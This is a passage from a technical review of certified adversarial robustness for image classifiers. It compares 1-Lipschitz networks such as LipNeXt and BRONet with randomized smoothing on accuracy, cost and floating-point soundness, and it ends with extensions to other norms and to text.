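The network also has to combine information from neighbouring pixels. Most image networks do this with convolutions, which take weighted sums over small neighbourhoods. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution of a single channel, wrapping around at the edges, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Apart from a possible change of sign, such a convolution just shifts the picture. LipNeXt therefore uses shifts, and each of its blocks works as follows:

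1. Add a learned number at each position, so that later layers can tell where a value came from.
2. Mix the channels with an orthogonal matrix.
3. Shift a sixteenth of the channels by one position in each of the four directions, and leave the rest in place.
4. Undo the mixing, apply another orthogonal matrix and add a constant to each channel.
5. Take the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

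None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs. Neither can the step after the last block, which computes the ℓ2 norm of each channel over all positions. Removing the shifts lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.14 from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting every channel instead gave 67.4%, perhaps because information about where features had been was lost.

A 1-Lipschitz network can still have such small gaps between its top two class scores that its certificates are useless, so the training loss favours a gap wide enough to certify a chosen radius. The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, a 1-Lipschitz convolutional network from 2025, on CIFAR-10. The last three columns give certified accuracy.

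| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.28 | Radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

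Without generated images, the larger LipNeXt did worse than the smaller one at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Generated images added more certified accuracy than the new design did. With them, a LipNeXt more than seven times the size of BRONet was only about one percentage point ahead at radii 0.28 and 0.42.

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for two radii:

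| Radius | Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| 0.14 | BRONet, generated images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| 0.14 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| 1.0 | LiResNet | 51 million | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| 1.0 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The eight-point gain at radius 1.0 is substantial, though the earlier network was very small. At radius 0.14, LipNeXt, trained here without generated images, is only half a point ahead of the BRONet trained with them.

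Hu and colleagues report that the gains do not level off with size. Their results support this better for width than for depth. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, making a 32-layer network four times as wide, with about 16 times the parameters, raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Deepening a narrower network from 32 to 128 layers raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

### Accuracy and cost compared with smoothing

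Smoothing certifies far more ImageNet images than LipNeXt does. At radius 1.0, LipNeXt certifies 22.4% of images, while Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 64% with smoothing, and Cohen and colleagues had already certified 37% in 2019. At radius 0.14, LipNeXt certifies 41.2%, compared with 56.1% for a noise-trained ResNet-50 tested by Zargarbashi and colleagues.

The methods are closer on CIFAR-10, where they are usually tested at slightly different radii. LipNeXt reaches 68.6% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.28, while the smoothed classifiers of Hedayatnia and colleagues and of Carlini and colleagues reach 69.6% and 79.3% at 0.25. Smoothing is clearly ahead at larger radii, with 62.8% and 65.5% at 0.5, compared with LipNeXt's 55.8% at 0.42.

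A 1-Lipschitz network needs one run per image, while Lin and colleagues say smoothing usually needs 10,000 to 100,000. Researchers therefore typically test smoothing on only 1% of ImageNet's validation images.

These comparisons don't separate the quality of the certificate from that of the network, because the smoothed classifiers are built on more accurate networks, some of them pretrained on other data. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* by applying both methods to the same 1-Lipschitz network. Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, so the network returns one list of scores per pixel.

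All these scores form a single 1-Lipschitz output, so an attacker has to divide a limited change in that output among the pixels. Suppose each pixel's prediction has a certified radius of 0.01. Changing n predictions then takes a perturbation of length at least 0.01√n, so a perturbation of length 0.1 can change at most 100 of the 16,384 predictions for a 128-by-128 image. Real pixels have different radii, so the certificate covers the worst case, in which the attacker changes the least robust predictions first.

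The Lipschitz bound is pessimistic because it assumes a change in output that may be larger than any real perturbation can cause. Even so, on photographs of pets with perturbations of length 0.1, smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy copies per image to certify a higher pixel accuracy than the bound did, and at that point it was about 2,000 times slower.

Smoothing did better with an unconstrained network. On street scenes of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the 1-Lipschitz network certified a pixel accuracy of 81.8% at radius 0.1 in about a tenth of a second. Smoothing the unconstrained network certified 53.5% with 60 noisy copies of each image and 83.1% with 80, and took about a minute per image. At radius 0.17, smoothing with 120 copies certified 84.8%, compared with 77.3% for the 1-Lipschitz network. Smoothing's advantage here probably comes mostly from the unconstrained network's higher accuracy.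 Massena and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard for their networks to match smoothing that uses many samples or a diffusion model.

The two approaches can also be combined. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) smoothed a LiResNet and estimated the radius from both the vote and the network's Lipschitz constant. On CIFAR-10, this brought certified accuracy closer to the accuracy measured under attack than the usual certificate did, though these figures are approximations and not guarantees.

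### How certain a deterministic certificate is

Smoothing's chance of issuing a false certificate is small and can be made far smaller with little loss of certified radius. This weakens Hu and colleagues' argument that the risk rules smoothing out for security-critical uses. Lipschitz certificates involve no sampling, but their proofs assume exact arithmetic and so don't account for computers' rounding errors.

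In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found that a formally verified certifier issued false certificates for all three networks tested, at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. In a 16-bit format, the radii rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009. At the standard radii, a search with 32-bit arithmetic found no false certificate for any test image.

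An attacker who controls the weights can do much more damage. Murray added a huge constant to every value in a network's last hidden layer and cancelled it in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this hardly changes the scores and leaves the certificates intact, but in practice the rounding errors become large compared with the scores. In the CIFAR-10 version, 370 certified test images (7.9%) had a differently classified image within the certified radius.

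Murray's remedy adds a proven bound on the rounding error to the required gap. It still takes milliseconds per image and lowers certified accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment recover most of the loss. These tests used small networks. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, which rounds about eight times as coarsely as the 16-bit format Murray tested, and Brau and colleagues warn that the validity of its constant depends on the arithmetic used throughout.

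Software can also miscalculate the Lipschitz constant. Power iteration approaches a spectral norm from below, so stopping it early makes the certified radius too large. Other methods avoid this error by approaching the norm from above.

### Expressiveness and clean accuracy

A common objection to 1-Lipschitz networks is that they are not flexible enough. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) observes that fitting the training data is generally harder for them than generalising from it, and proposes a more flexible activation.

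The constraint still allows complicated decision boundaries. For any boundary between two classes, the distance from an input to the boundary, counted as positive on one side and negative on the other, is a 1-Lipschitz function with exactly that boundary. It would give every image the largest certificate possible. Brau and colleagues cite proofs that some 1-Lipschitz designs can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. The case of several outputs is still open, and the proofs do not show that training will find a good approximation.

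Training for large gaps seems to cause much of the loss in clean accuracy. The two largest LipNeXt networks for ImageNet have the same design and the same constraint, but the one trained for radius 0.14 has 57.0% clean accuracy and the one trained for radius 1.0 has 41.0%.

Designers also cannot start from the best pretrained models. Many of these use attention, which weights parts of the input by products of the input with itself. The slope of this operation grows without limit as the input values grow, so standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

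*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the pretrained network and rejects suspicious inputs instead. If a perturbation of limited length has changed the label, the perturbed image must be near the decision boundary, so the gap between its top two scores must be small. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the detectors rejected every successful attack tested within the limit, with a formal guarantee for 62% to 82% of them. But at radius 0.5, one detector also rejected 93.6% of clean images. Adversarially training the network cut this to 32.2%, so the detector still depends on a classifier that is less sensitive to attacks.

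### Beyond the ℓ2 norm

Most of these guarantees are for the ℓ2 norm, and they shrink by a factor of √d when converted to ℓ∞, as smoothing's guarantees do. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.42 covers ℓ∞ changes of only about 2/255.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states the certificate for any ℓp norm, not only ℓ2. For ℓ∞, the radius is half the gap divided by the Lipschitz constant in that norm. However, orthogonal matrices preserve only ℓ2 lengths. A rotation can turn 1,024 changes of 0.01 into a single change of 0.32, which multiplies the ℓ∞ norm by 32. A network with a small Lipschitz constant in the ℓ∞ norm therefore needs different layers.

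The same method works for text. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) bounds how much a classifier's scores can change with each insertion, deletion or replacement, so one run certifies robustness to a number of edits. Smoothing certified more examples in one dataset at every setting tested, but it substantially lowered accuracy on unaltered text.
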